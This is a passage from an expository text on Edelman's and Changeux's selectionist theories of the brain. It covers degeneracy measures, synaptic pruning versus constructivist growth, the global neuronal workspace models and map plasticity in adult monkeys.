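A high value means that small subsets can do more of the job than their size would suggest.

For example, suppose that three elements and the output are all copies of the same random bit. Each element carries 1 bit of information about the output, and so do all three together, so redundancy is 3 − 1 = 2. For degeneracy, single elements contribute 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, pairs contribute 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the full set contributes 0, for a total of 1.

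Now let the elements be a, b and a XOR b, which equals 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match, and let the output be the pair (a, b). Each element alone still carries 1 bit, but the total is now 2 bits, so redundancy falls to 3 − 2 = 1. Single elements contribute 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 to degeneracy and pairs contribute 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, for a total of 1 again. Any two elements determine the whole output, although no two are alike. For example, if a is lost, b and a XOR b still determine the output.

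Two further cases, one with a third independent bit c, help to show what the numbers mean.

| Elements | Output | Redundancy (bits) | Degeneracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (a, b, c) | 0 | 0 |
| a, a, a | a | 2 | 1 |
| a, b, a XOR b | (a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | a XOR b | −1 | −0.5 |

Independent elements with separate jobs score zero on both measures. The last row is negative because neither bit alone gives any information about whether the two differ. Three identical copies score as high on degeneracy as three different elements do, because the formula uses only information about the output, not the structure of the elements. Identifying a system whose parts differ therefore requires the redundancy score and some knowledge of how the parts are built, as well as the degeneracy score.

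The published definition adds a perturbation step that these examples leave out. Mutual information has no direction, so an element may share information with the output because it drives the output, because the output drives it, or because something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject uncorrelated random noise into a subset of elements and measure how much information that subset then shares with the output. In a model with no activity of its own, the mutual information is zero beforehand, so any that appears afterward results from the noise. They repeat this for subsets of every size and use the resulting values in both formulas.

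Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, tested the measure on simulated networks of ten on-off elements, a common model of gene regulation, and found several weaknesses. Cutting connections at first appeared to increase degeneracy, because an isolated element never changed its state and the measure did not distinguish this from robust performance. When every element had a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered degeneracy as expected. Some individual networks gave negative values, whose biological meaning is unclear. The worst problem is that the measure as defined is impractical to compute even for networks of moderate size. A set of 100 on-off elements has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to simulate, and a neuronal group of several hundred cells would have even more.

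Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, recounts that Tononi and colleagues found that degeneracy rose with complexity in their small models. Complexity here means that the parts of a system are specialized but act together. It is low when neurons fire independently or all fire in step. The correlation would fit a theory in which specialized maps have to cooperate, but it may partly result from how the two measures are defined, since both are built from mutual information among subsets of the system.

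### What degeneracy does for the theory

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from the genetic code, where several base triplets specify the same amino acid, to the immune system and the brain. They considered it both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

The theory of neuronal group selection needs degeneracy for two reasons. First, if only one exact wiring could do a job, a developmental process that leaves the details to chance would almost never produce it. The pyloric models suggest that many different wirings could work. Second, selection needs variants whose differences can come to matter. Circuits that do the same job today may respond differently when conditions change, as the crab ganglia did in the heat. Jean-Pierre Changeux, who developed a parallel theory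 in Paris, had earlier made a related point in his "variability" theorem.

But degeneracy is much stronger evidence that selection is possible than that it happens. The variety in the pyloric studies is between animals. Each lobster has only one pyloric circuit, so there are no alternatives to select from through experience. Edelman's primary repertoire requires many variants within one brain, all available for the same task. In the 2004 study, a large repertoire did exist before any selection, but it consisted of computer models, and the researchers selected among them by comparing each one with the lobster recordings.

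The pyloric rhythm also does not depend on learning from one moment to the next, since it continues in a ganglion removed from the animal. Prinz and colleagues offer another explanation for the agreement between animals, suggesting that each network has a target level of activity and that its cells adjust their channels and synapses until they reach it. This process, homeostasis, resembles the engineer's feedback that Edelman contrasted with reentry. Two animals could start from different wiring, adjust different properties and arrive at the same rhythm without any competition between circuits.

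Researchers are still studying whether such adjustment can work. A neuron can sense its own activity, but it has no obvious way to sense whether the whole circuit is keeping time. Prinz and colleagues asked whether rules that operate within single cells would be enough, or whether the animal also needs to monitor the circuit's performance, for example through signals from the muscles. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* examines that question using simplified pyloric circuits produced by an evolutionary search. Even among circuits with closely similar timing, 7 of the 15 adjustable properties varied across more than 94% of their allowed range. The search selected circuits that worked, and the homeostatic rules then had to keep them working.

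## Pruned synapses: does the developing brain select or construct?

A lobster has only one pyloric circuit, but a young mammal's nervous system forms many more connections than it keeps. Edelman cited this "enormous synaptic loss" as part of the evidence that variation and selection shape the brain. His critics replied that young neurons also grow a great deal, and that experience guides this growth. If they are right, experience helps create the variants that, in Edelman's theory, it only selects among.

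### Surplus inputs at the muscle fiber

The simplest case is the junction between nerve and muscle. In an adult mammal, a muscle fiber normally gets its input from one motor neuron, but in a newborn rat or mouse several motor neurons contact the same fiber. Physiologists count them by recording from the fiber while stimulating the nerve with increasingly strong shocks. The response jumps by a step each time a shock becomes strong enough to fire another of the fiber's neurons. Over roughly the first two weeks after birth, the number of steps falls to one. The surplus motor neurons survive, but they withdraw their branches from some fibers and keep them on others. Blocking activity in the nerve slows this process.

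This looks like selection because the competing inputs exist before the competition begins, activity affects how it proceeds, and only one input remains. But the inputs all carry much the same command to the same muscle, so the competition does more to determine how many neurons drive a fiber than which of several different circuits works best.

Growth continues during this pruning. In *The neural basis of cognitive development*, Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) argue at length against selectionist accounts. They cite a textbook by Dale Purves and Jeff Lichtman, who report that axons at this junction become more complex overall as the animal matures.

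### Counting synapses in the cortex

In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues published synapse counts from the motor, touch, visual, prefrontal and limbic cortex of rhesus monkeys of different ages. Synapse density peaked between 2 and 4 months of age in all five regions and then fell steeply. Selectionists welcomed the result, from which Rakic's team inferred that a single internal signal controls the formation of synapses and that experience can affect only which ones survive.

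Two later findings complicated it, as Quartz and Sejnowski recount. In the monkey's visual cortex, cells in adjacent sublayers reached some milestones almost four weeks apart, a difference that averaging over all cells had hidden. The two kinds of cell get different signals from the eye, and when experimenters reduced that difference by depriving the animals of normal vision, the timetables moved closer together. In 1994, Jean-Pierre Bourgeois, Rakic and a colleague reported on a larger sample of macaque prefrontal cortex. Synaptic density still peaked at about 2 months, but it did not begin to fall until puberty, and then fell gradually until age 20, the oldest age they sampled.

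The human evidence long depended on a 1979 study by Peter Huttenlocher, who counted synapses in one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborn to age 91. Psychologists often cited it as evidence that children learn by pruning. The sample included no brains between the ages of 1 and 5 or between 8 and 15, and the study found no significant difference in synaptic density between ages 1 and 8.

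Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, filled some of these gaps. They used the Golgi method, which stains a small fraction of neurons completely, to count spines on 50-micrometer stretches of dendrite. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and spines are small protrusions that carry many of its excitatory synapses. Spine density rose during infancy, peaked in childhood at two to three times the adult value, and did not fall to the adult level until about age 30. In one layer, the decline began at 7 to 9 years on some branches and not until 17 on others. Only 11 of the brains came from people between 15 months and 28 years old, so these ages are approximate, but the difference between children and adults is large.

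Synapse growth peaks in mid-childhood in humans and in early infancy in macaques, according to Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014) in *In the Light of Evolution*.

Synaptic density can fall without a loss of synapses, because dendrites lengthen. Quartz and Sejnowski emphasized this, citing a 1961 study in which the lower dendrites of a typical frontal cell had a total length of about 200 micrometers at birth, more than 2,000 at six months, about 3,000 at two years and nearly 7,000 in adulthood. If length more than doubles while density halves, the total number of synapses doesn't fall. But Petanjek and colleagues cite newer measurements in which the dendrites of the cells they studied reach roughly their adult length in the third year. If so, growth can't explain the later fall in density, and a cell whose density drops from two or three times the adult value to the adult value loses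 between half and two thirds of its spines.

Net synapse loss also starts after a child has learned to walk, talk and perhaps read, so it can't be the mechanism of that learning.

The counts also don't show turnover. Suppose a stretch of dendrite has 100 spines one year and 90 the next. It may have lost 10 and gained none, or lost 60 and gained 50. Each brain in these studies came from a different individual and was examined at a single age, so nobody saw a particular spine appear or vanish.

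### What each side predicts

In the selectionist view, the growing brain forms connections regardless of their use, and activity then determines which ones stay. Jean-Pierre Changeux, whose theory of synapse stabilization dates from 1973, wrote with Stanislas Dehaene in 1989 that "activity does not create novel connections" but helps eliminate existing ones.

In *Is neural development Darwinian?* (1996), Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle challenged the idea that the branches of growing neurons, and perhaps whole neurons, compete for space and nutrition. Raevsky, Alexandrov and colleagues trace this idea to the nineteenth-century embryologist Wilhelm Roux. Purves had argued that activity mainly regulates how much neurons grow, and has much less to do with preserving useful connections from an early excess. Quartz and Sejnowski called their version of this position neural constructivism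 and extended it to how children learn.

The two positions differ on three points.

| | Selection | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| When do branches grow? | Before the activity that tests them, in one burst or in several | All through development, while activity is shaping them |
| Is the growth aimed? | No. Branches sprout widely, and the misplaced ones disappear | Yes, loosely. Activity makes new branches more likely where they will be useful |
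| Is the early surplus random? | Yes, and it is the stock of variants that selection needs | Partly. It consists of the errors of an imprecise search |

Both positions predict that some connections will disappear. Elimination alone therefore cannot decide between them.

### Evidence that activity guides growth

In the cat's visual cortex, the axons that carry signals from the two eyes end in alternating stripes. Early researchers traced these axons with a radioactive label and saw the two eyes' inputs overlap at first and separate later, which suggested pruning. But the label was too blurry to show single axons. In 1993, Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker stained individual axons and found that some early branches did retract. During the first week of separation, however, the median number of branch points rose from 34.5 to 96, and total length rose from 7,538 to 12,848 micrometers.

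Another team closed one eye of young cats. Among the axons the team examined, those serving the closed eye failed to grow, while those serving the open eye grew faster and farther than usual. On the pruning account, the closed eye's axons should instead have lost territory they already held.

Studies of dendrites bear more directly on whether growth is aimed. After experimenters removed a newborn hamster's eyes, cells in a visual center of the midbrain grew dendrites toward the remaining inputs, which carried touch signals, and most of the cells then responded to touch. In frogs given a third eye, inputs from two eyes formed stripes in a region that normally serves only one, and the dendrites there tended to stay within a stripe. Frogs don't normally have these stripes, so they are unlikely to have inherited a plan for keeping dendrites inside them.

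Growth can also follow learning in adults. Rats that learned difficult movements gained 25 percent more synapses on certain cells of the cerebellum, while rats that exercised with little to learn gained none.

These results show that activity affects where structure ends up. Most come from comparing animals of different ages or with different treatments, so they don't show how the structure got there. For example, a dendrite might sprout in every direction and keep only the branches that receive signals.

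Quartz and Sejnowski also favored construction because of results in the mathematics of learning. A small network can represent only a narrow class of solutions and fails if the right one lies outside it. A large network can represent far more, but it needs a great many examples to rule out the wrong ones. A network that grows as it learns does not have to fix its size beforehand. T. Elliott and Nigel Shadbolt, who also doubted selectionism, pointed out that these results concern networks that add whole units. In a brain, those would be new neurons, but the biological evidence was about new branches. Their objection does not affect the evidence for growth, but it removes much of the support for its supposed advantage in learning.

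### The selectionists' replies

In commentaries published with Quartz and Sejnowski's paper, selectionists complained that it caricatured their view. Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Stanislas Dehaene said that synapses form in many overlapping waves, each followed by selection. The total can therefore stay level for years, and blind sprouting followed by pruning can look like directed growth. Changeux had earlier written that synapses multiply "in successive waves from birth to puberty", in a passage Cziko quotes in *Brain Evolution and Development*. Overlapping waves make selectionism compatible with the synapse counts but also harder to test, since a rise, a plateau and a fall would all fit it.

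Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene also noted that infants of 8 to 10 months can distinguish speech sounds that their own language does not use, but largely lose this ability by 10 to 12 months. This resembles selection from a rich initial stock, but it is weak evidence about synapses. In the prefrontal cells that Petanjek and colleagues studied, spine density was still rising toward its childhood peak at that age. The comparison is indirect because other areas handle speech sounds, but it shows that an ability can narrow while parts of the cortex are still adding synapses.

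George Reeke, who built simulations with Edelman, denied that selection requires the physical loss of synapses. In his view, weakening a synapse is enough, and the weakened circuit remains available for later use. This is a fair account of the theory, but it makes the pruning data less useful to Edelman, because synapse loss is not a test of selection if selection can happen without it.

Reeke objected mainly on logical grounds, arguing that activity cannot show whether a synapse is useful until the synapse exists and transmits signals. If growth reliably produced the right synapse in advance, the effect would come before the cause. He compared such growth to a mutation that arises because the organism needs it.

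The objection succeeds against the idea that growth is perfectly aimed, but has less force if growth only improves the odds of a useful connection. In a simulation that Quartz and Sejnowski were developing with Read Montague, the chance that a dendrite would branch or retract at a given point depended on the strength of nearby synapses. Inputs that fire together tend to carry related signals, so a new branch near strong synapses is more likely than average to find a useful partner. They used nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through tissue, as the signal that coordinates neighboring synapses. They took this idea from Joseph Gally, who later wrote about reentry with Edelman, and his colleagues.

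Reeke answered that a diffusing gas reaches all the synapses in a small region about equally, so later activity has to determine the fate of each one. He therefore counted the mechanism as selection, while Quartz and Sejnowski counted it as construction because activity influences what gets built. By this point the two sides disagreed mainly about what to call the mechanism.

They still disagreed about how much selectionism could concede. Quartz and Sejnowski quoted Edelman's 1987 statement that outside influences neither establish nor rearrange neural circuitry "instructively". They argued that this statement is false if activity helps determine where branches form, no matter how many waves of growth there are. They added that a brain would waste energy if it built surplus connections everywhere in case some proved useful.

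### Watching branches come and go

Activity can produce the same anatomy by selecting which branches survive or by directing where new ones form. Suppose that 100 new branches form in a region with an active half and a quiet half. If 50 form in each half, and 80 percent survive in the active half but 20 percent in the quiet half, 40 branches remain in the active half and 10 in the quiet half. The same numbers remain if 80 form in the active half and 20 in the quiet half, and half of each set survive. Activity biases survival in the first case and formation in the second, so only the first is selection among branches that already exist. The difference can be measured, but only by observing the branches as they form.

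By the 1990s, researchers were already imaging the same axons and dendrites repeatedly, and both sides cited such work. Quartz and Sejnowski concluded that growth and elimination occur together, as they would in a directed but imprecise search. Olaf Sporns, then at Edelman's institute, emphasized the many small, seemingly random events that add up to a change in a neuron's shape. The images support both descriptions, because events can be random and still occur at biased rates.

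Later imaging in rodents suggests that the supply of structural variants shrinks with age. Petanjek and colleagues cite experiments in which spines in the young cortex change readily but gradually become stable, and most then last for the rest of the animal's life.

Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, help eliminate synapses in the developing brain by engulfing them. In young mice, they engulf more connections from an eye that experimenters have silenced than from an active one. They therefore provide a physical way for neural activity to influence which connections disappear. This doesn't count against constructivism, which also needs a way to clear away errors.

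The anatomist Arnold Scheibel, another commentator on Quartz and Sejnowski, had evidence for both processes from his own field. In some experiments, rodents in stimulating surroundings had fewer but larger synapses than other rodents. In Broca's area, a region of the human cortex involved in speech, the outer branches of dendrites seemed to grow during childhood while some of the inner branches shrank. He thought learning involved both gain and loss.

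### What a mixed answer costs the theory

Scheibel's conclusion fits the evidence best. Young nervous systems grow and prune at the same time, and activity affects both. The data rule out both the strongest selectionist claim, that activity can only eliminate synapses, and the view that development is only growth. They don't yet establish how much improvement comes from biased formation of synapses and how much from biased survival.

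Edelman's first tenet is compatible with some of this. He never required growth to end before selection began, and he allowed correlated activity to influence which structures develop. But the mixed answer weakens the idea of a primary repertoire, because if activity guides growth, experience has already helped to shape that repertoire. The requirement that variants precede the signal may still hold for each branch, but it no longer holds for the repertoire as a whole.

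A further problem is that all these studies count synapses, spines, axons or dendrites, whereas Edelman's unit of selection is the neuronal group. A muscle fiber that keeps one of several inputs shows competition between connections. Selection among groups would require a developing cortex to keep one neuronal group and discard a rival, and nobody in this dispute showed that happening.

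## Changeux's parallel theory and its path to the global workspace

Jean-Pierre Changeux, a French molecular biologist, published a selectionist theory of the brain in 1973, five years before Edelman's. It concerned single synapses, so the evidence from developing muscles and brains bears on it more directly than on Edelman's theory of neuronal groups. Changeux later applied selection to thoughts. He and the cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene built a series of simulated networks on that idea, which led to the global neuronal workspace, a leading theory of consciousness.

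Edelman took the idea of selection from antibodies, while Changeux had encountered it in enzymes. As a doctoral student under Jacques Monod in Paris, Changeux studied an enzyme that a chemical signal can switch off by binding outside the active site. In 1965 Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Changeux proposed that the protein switches spontaneously between a few shapes, and that the signal makes one shape more common by binding to it. The competing explanation was that the signal molds the protein into a new shape. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Changeux calls the first mechanism "Darwinian" selection and the second "Lamarckian" instruction.

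### Synapses that stabilize or regress

*A Theory of the Epigenesis of Neuronal Networks by Selective Stabilization of Synapses* (Changeux, Courrège and Danchin, 1973) sets out a mathematical model of how activity shapes a growing network. "Epigenesis" here means the interaction between genes and their surroundings that produces an organism's traits. In *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, Changeux takes this definition from the biologist Conrad Waddington.

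In the model, genes determine the types of neuron, the connections that can form between them and the rules by which synapses change. A new synapse is labile, meaning it transmits signals but may not last. It can become stable, or it can regress and permanently stop transmitting. A stable synapse can become labile again. The fate of a labile synapse depends on the receiving neuron's activity over the preceding period, and therefore on all the signals that reach that neuron, so one input can affect the survival of another. The activity may come from the senses or arise spontaneously.

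Changeux and Danchin developed the idea in a 1976 article in *Nature* and compared it with biological evidence, including the loss of surplus nerve inputs to muscle fibers.

The 1973 paper also contains the variability theorem, which states that the same incoming signals can stabilize different sets of connections and still give the network the same relation between input and output. For example, suppose neurons A and B always fire together, either can make neuron C fire, and only one of the two synapses on C will become stable. In one animal A's synapse survives, and in another B's does. C fires on the same occasions in both animals, and the difference would matter only if A and B later began to fire separately.

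The theorem resembles degeneracy, but it concerns differences between brains that behave alike, as in the lobsters. Edelman's theory required such variety within a single brain.

Changeux concluded from the model that "to learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus" (quoted in *Universal Selection Theory and the Second Darwinian Revolution*). He still describes growth and selection as coming in successive waves. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, his 2021 paper with two colleagues, estimates that about half of the adult brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses form after birth, at about a million per second. At that rate, they would take about 16 years to form.

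### Mental Darwinism

Changeux (1988), in *Cerveau et apprentissage*, distinguished "neural" Darwinism, which concerns the development of the nervous system, from "mental" Darwinism, which concerns the succession of mental representations. In mental Darwinism, the brain spontaneously produces brief patterns of activity called prerepresentations, which act as guesses about the world or about what to do. A pattern becomes more stable if it matches signals from the senses or leads to reward, and otherwise it fades. Patterns can form and fade while the brain works on a single problem, so selection can happen faster than synapses grow.

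In *Neural networks that learn temporal sequences by selection*, Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal (1987) turned this proposal into a working model based on birdsong. Young sparrows listen to adult songs and memorize them. Later they produce almost unstructured sounds, then four or five times as many syllables as they need, and finally drop the extra ones.

The simulated network had up to 50 clusters of about 100 neurons each. It detected sequences with synaptic triads, groups of three neurons in which neuron A can excite neuron B only if neuron C has been active for about a tenth of a second just before. B therefore responds to C followed by A. The network had three layers: a sensory layer that carried the song presented to the network, a layer of internal clusters that generated their own sequences, and a layer of input clusters between them that received signals from both.

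Without a song, the network produced nearly random sequences. A weak incoming song sometimes agreed with the sequence the network was generating and sometimes conflicted with it. The network learned only during periods of agreement, which the researchers called resonance, so the conflicts gradually disappeared. After training, the network could fill in notes missing from the end of a song.

In one test, the researchers left out the connection that would let note 2 follow note 1. When they played 1-2-3, the network inserted a 3 between the first two notes and could learn only this altered version. They concluded that an organism can't learn more than its prerepresentations already contain. But this result depended on keeping the sensory signals weak. With stronger signals, the network could take on the song's pattern, and it then processed what the researchers called "instructions". Whether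 such a network learns by selection or instruction therefore depends partly on how strong the sensory signals are relative to its internal ones, which nobody had measured in a bird.

Later models used reward in place of a match with perception. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, a person sorts cards by color, shape or number, but the tester doesn't reveal the rule and changes it without notice. Dehaene and Changeux's 1991 network had clusters that each stood for one rule, and an error shifted activity from one cluster to another. *[Re] The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a later attempt to reproduce the model, lists three abilities the network needed: changing a rule after an error, remembering rules that had failed, and evaluating a choice internally against past outcomes. When Dehaene and Changeux lesioned the network, it behaved like patients with frontal lobe damage, who often keep using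 a rule after it stops working.

The lesion result supports the idea that frontal circuits generate and test rules, but the network did not have to discover the rules because its designers had supplied a cluster for each one. In *A hierarchical neuronal network for planning behavior*, Dehaene and Changeux (1997) turned to the Tower of London test, a puzzle that requires planning a sequence of moves with beads on pegs.

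### Learning to name the ink

In the Stroop task, a person sees a color word printed in ink of another color, such as "red" in green ink, and has to name the ink color. This takes effort because reading is the stronger habit. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) presents a simulated network that learns this task without any units designed to represent the rule.

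The lower part of the network has four units for words, four for ink colors and four for spoken names. Each word unit and each color unit excites the matching name unit, and the connections from the word units are stronger. The upper part is the workspace. Its units excite one another and have random, patchy connections to and from the units below. Each unit stands for about 100 neurons.

Signals from the workspace scale the input to a lower unit. The unit's activity is

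S = sigmoid(A × F(D)),

where A is its ordinary input, D is the signal from the workspace, and the sigmoid function converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. F equals 1 when D is zero, approaches 2 when D is strongly positive, and approaches 0 when D is strongly negative. The workspace can therefore nearly double a unit's input or almost cancel it.

After each response, the network receives a reward signal R, which is +1 if the response was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The signal has three effects.

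- **Vigilance.** This number, V, modulates activity in the whole workspace. An error moves it halfway to 1, and a correct response lowers it by a tenth. If V is 0.2, an error raises it to 0.6, and a correct response then lowers it to 0.54.
- **Stability.** An error halves the temporary strength of the connections between workspace units that were active together. The current pattern tends to break up, and another can replace it. The connections recover over later trials.
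- **Lasting change.** Connections between excitatory units change by Δw = ε R S_pre (2S_post − 1), where ε sets the speed of learning and S_pre and S_post are the activities of the sending and receiving units. After a correct response, an active unit's connection to another active unit grows stronger, and its connection to a quiet unit grows weaker. After an error, the changes are reversed.

In a run of 200 trials, the researchers introduced the Stroop task without warning after trial 20. The network kept naming the word and made a series of errors. Vigilance rose, and for about 30 trials varying patterns of activity appeared in the workspace. Patterns that led to errors tended not to return. Eventually the network settled on one that amplified the color units and suppressed the word units. Simulations with different initial connections always reached such a pattern, after about 5 to 50 trials,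 although the units involved differed from run to run.

For a while, the network needed this pattern to perform correctly, and any lapse in workspace activity produced an error. These lapses show what temporary loss of the workspace would do, although the study did not simulate lesions. With practice, the connections from colors to names grew stronger and those from words to names grew weaker. The lower units could then do the task alone, and workspace activity faded.

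This is a clearer case of selection than the card-sorting model. The useful connections exist before the task begins, and a signal that indicates only success or failure can't specify which workspace units should be active. But the same signal modifies those connections, so some of the improvement comes from reshaping the patterns. The researchers did not measure how much. They also chose a patchy layout that ensured suitable connections existed for this small task, and they left open how varied the initial wiring must be for a network to learn several tasks.

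### From mental effort to conscious access

Dehaene and colleagues presented the 1998 model as an account of conscious effort, but their reasoning applied to consciousness more broadly. Once people are conscious of something, they can evaluate it, remember it, act on it or talk about it, yet no single brain area receives signals from all the others. They proposed that neurons with long axons, most of them in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, connect the systems for perception, movement, memory, evaluation and attention into a global workspace. Many specialized processes can run at once outside the workspace, but only one pattern of activity can occupy it at a time.

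The idea of a global workspace came from Baars. Changeux and Dehaene (2008) credit him with it in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, but note that he based it mainly on the brainstem's reticular formation and the thalamus, and mentioned connections within the cortex only in passing. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) likewise put Baars's book first and described the 1998 model as the start of the neuronal version.

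*Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), by Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, extended the workspace to conscious access in general. It starts from evidence that much processing happens without consciousness, that consciousness requires attention, and that some tasks, such as holding information over time or combining operations in a new way, require consciousness. On this account, a person becomes conscious of a stimulus when workspace neurons make it available across the brain. A word flashed too briefly to see can still influence activity in the motor cortex, so processing alone is not enough for consciousness.

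Changeux and his coauthors were the first to publish a theory of selection among synapses, in 1973. Edelman was the first to propose selection among neuronal groups, and he tied reentry to consciousness in 1978. Baars published his psychological theory in 1988, and the neuronal workspace model and Tononi and Edelman's account of the dynamic core both appeared in 1998. Changeux's and Edelman's groups knew each other's work. Edelman cited Changeux and Danchin on development in his 1993 review. The birdsong paper compared its clusters to Edelman's groups and listed "neural Darwinism" among its keywords in the same year that Edelman's book of that name appeared.

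### How the two theories differ

Changeux thought selection acted on synapses during development and on patterns of activity during thought, whereas Edelman's unit of selection was the neuronal group. The clusters in the birdsong model resemble Edelman's groups, but they exist from the start, and learning selects among the connections between them. Changeux's version is easier to test in a growing nervous system, but it is also closer to the kind of selection that Crick said almost any theory of neural networks could claim.

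Reward is more specific in the workspace model than value is in Edelman's simulations. The researchers decide which response to the Stroop task is correct, whereas Edelman's simulated creature has only a general bias toward seeing. Reward also acts sooner, since an error can break up the current pattern before lasting synaptic changes have had much effect. The theories differ less on this point than the simulations do, because both rely on neuromodulators that reach many neurons, and Changeux and Dehaene expect a brain to evaluate some of its own patterns before acting.

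The theories disagree more sharply about the prefrontal cortex. Changeux and Dehaene hold that workspace neurons are spread through the cortex but are especially dense in prefrontal, cingulate and parietal areas. Edelman and colleagues also gave frontal areas a part in conscious processing, but they pointed out, citing a 1941 report, that consciousness can survive the loss of the frontal cortex. By contrast, destroying certain nuclei in the thalamus can end consciousness permanently. The survival of consciousness after frontal damage counts against a workspace that only the frontal lobes can sustain, but less against one spread over several regions. A 2025 test that supporters of rival theories helped to design also examined the prefrontal contribution.

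Selection is also less central to the workspace theory's account of consciousness than to Edelman's. It helps to explain how the brain finds a useful pattern and why one thought replaces another, but a content is conscious because the workspace broadcasts it. An engineer could in principle wire a network by hand to broadcast contents, without competing variants or reward. Edelman treated reentry itself as a selective process, and he and his colleagues described selection as continuing within the dynamic core under the influence of value systems.

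Changeux's recent modeling also separates selection from consciousness. *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, which he published with two colleagues in 2022, includes a network that learns to recognize handwritten digits by stabilizing some synapses and pruning others. The researchers counted synapses below 25 percent strength as eliminated and those above 75 percent as selected. They classified the digit task as nonconscious perception.

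## The monkey's hand map: selection by experience in the adult brain

Edelman's second tenet, experiential selection, applies to adult as well as growing animals. Much of his evidence for it came from adult owl monkeys and squirrel monkeys. In the early 1980s, Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and their colleagues cut nerves or removed fingers in these monkeys and found that the borders in the brain's map of the hand moved.

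### How far and how fast the borders moved

The map is in area 3b, a strip of cortex that receives touch signals from the skin by way of the thalamus. To draw it, the experimenters lowered a microelectrode into the cortex at several hundred points. At each point they found the neurons' receptive field, the patch of skin that made them fire when touched. Nearby points normally have overlapping receptive fields, but the border between one finger's territory and the next is sharp, and neurons near it usually respond to only one of the two fingers.

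The median nerve carries touch signals from the front of the thumb, index finger and middle finger. Cutting it deprives a large part of the map of its usual input. In *Cortical Representational Plasticity*, Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues (1988) reviewed their experiments and reported that neurons in a silenced zone began responding to touch elsewhere on the skin almost immediately. After a cut to a single nerve, the whole zone was usually active again within a few days, and the map kept changing for several weeks.

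When the experimenters amputated one finger, the neighboring fingers and the palm took over all of its territory in the map. When they amputated two, part of their territory stayed silent, and no patch of skin's place in the map shifted by more than about 0.7 mm. Across all the area 3b experiments, most shifts were under 1 mm, and the largest were 1.5 to 2 mm.

The map also changed without injury. Six monkeys performed a task that heavily stimulated the tips of a few fingers, in one case for about an hour a day over three months. The territory of those fingertips grew substantially in all six. About half of the gain came from other parts of the hand's map, and the rest came from the neighboring area, 3a. As a territory grew, its receptive fields shrank, so the map represented that skin in finer detail.

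In another experiment, surgeons joined a monkey's middle and ring fingers for seven months. The border between the two fingers in the cortical map disappeared, and neurons across a broad strip of cortex responded to both. Nearly all of these neurons still responded to both fingers after the surgeons separated them. Since the operation left the nerves largely undisturbed, the border seems to depend on which patches of skin are stimulated together.

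### Why Edelman inferred groups

Edelman based his argument on how sharp the borders were. He wrote that they were at most one or two cells thick, before and after they moved, although the branches of each incoming axon spread much more widely. Cells on both sides of a border therefore receive many of the same signals. If each cell's inputs were selected independently, he expected a "salt and pepper" mixture instead of a clean line.

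A small calculation supports him. Suppose that ten neighboring cells receive equally strong signals from two fingers, and that each comes to respond to one finger at random. The chance that all ten respond to the same finger is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. A uniform patch of cortex therefore suggests that neighboring cells influence one another. Edelman went further and concluded that the cells form groups, which compete for inputs as units. But the sharp borders could arise without such groups, because cells that influence their neighbors can come to respond to the same finger without belonging to any lasting unit.

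### The 1987 model

Pearson, Finkel and Edelman (1987), in *Plasticity in the organization of adult cerebral cortical maps*, built a computer model of map plasticity based on group selection. They started from the idea that continuing competition sets both the borders of a map and the receptive fields of its neurons.

In Edelman's theory, synaptic changes are often heterosynaptic, meaning that activity at one synapse affects others on the same cell. Together with local excitation, such changes can produce neuronal groups, for example in a sheet of cells that receive signals from both the front and the back of the hand.

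1. A touch on the front of the hand activates the cells whose inputs from the front happen to be slightly stronger.
2. These cells excite their neighbors, so a whole patch fires together.
3. The connections within the patch strengthen, and so do its inputs from the front. Its inputs from the back lose influence.
4. A cell at the edge of two patches joins the one that excites it more. If one surface of the hand receives more stimulation, its patches win more of these cells and the border moves.

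According to Edelman, the simulation showed how groups can keep a border sharp while shifting it systematically as stimulation changes, which is the main pattern in the monkeys. Crick thought this simulation showed groups forming rather than selection among existing ones.

Other models could also explain changes in maps. In 1986 Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten modeled plasticity in the touch map with a variant of Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map. In Kohonen's method, the unit that best matches an input adjusts its connections to match it more closely, and so do its neighbors. This is closer to instruction than to selection. *Neural Network Simulation of Somatosensory Representational Plasticity* reports simulations by Merzenich's own laboratory of finger amputation and nerve cuts. It concluded that the sizes of territories and receptive fields are not enough to tell which of the brain's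 many circuits cause a change. The 1987 model's success therefore shows only that competition between groups could move the borders.

### Groups defined by timing

Izhikevich, Gally and Edelman (2004), in *Spike-timing Dynamics of Neuronal Groups*, simulated 100,000 neurons with reentrant connections and more realistic timing, so that signals took different times to travel along different axons. Synapses followed spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires.

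Suppose a signal takes 8 milliseconds to travel from neuron A to neuron C and 3 milliseconds from B to C. If A and B fire at the same moment, their signals reach C separately and may have little effect. If A fires 5 milliseconds before B, the signals arrive together and can make C fire. Both synapses then strengthen, so C responds more reliably the next time A and B fire with that timing. The three neurons now form part of a group that fires in a fixed sequence rather than simultaneously.

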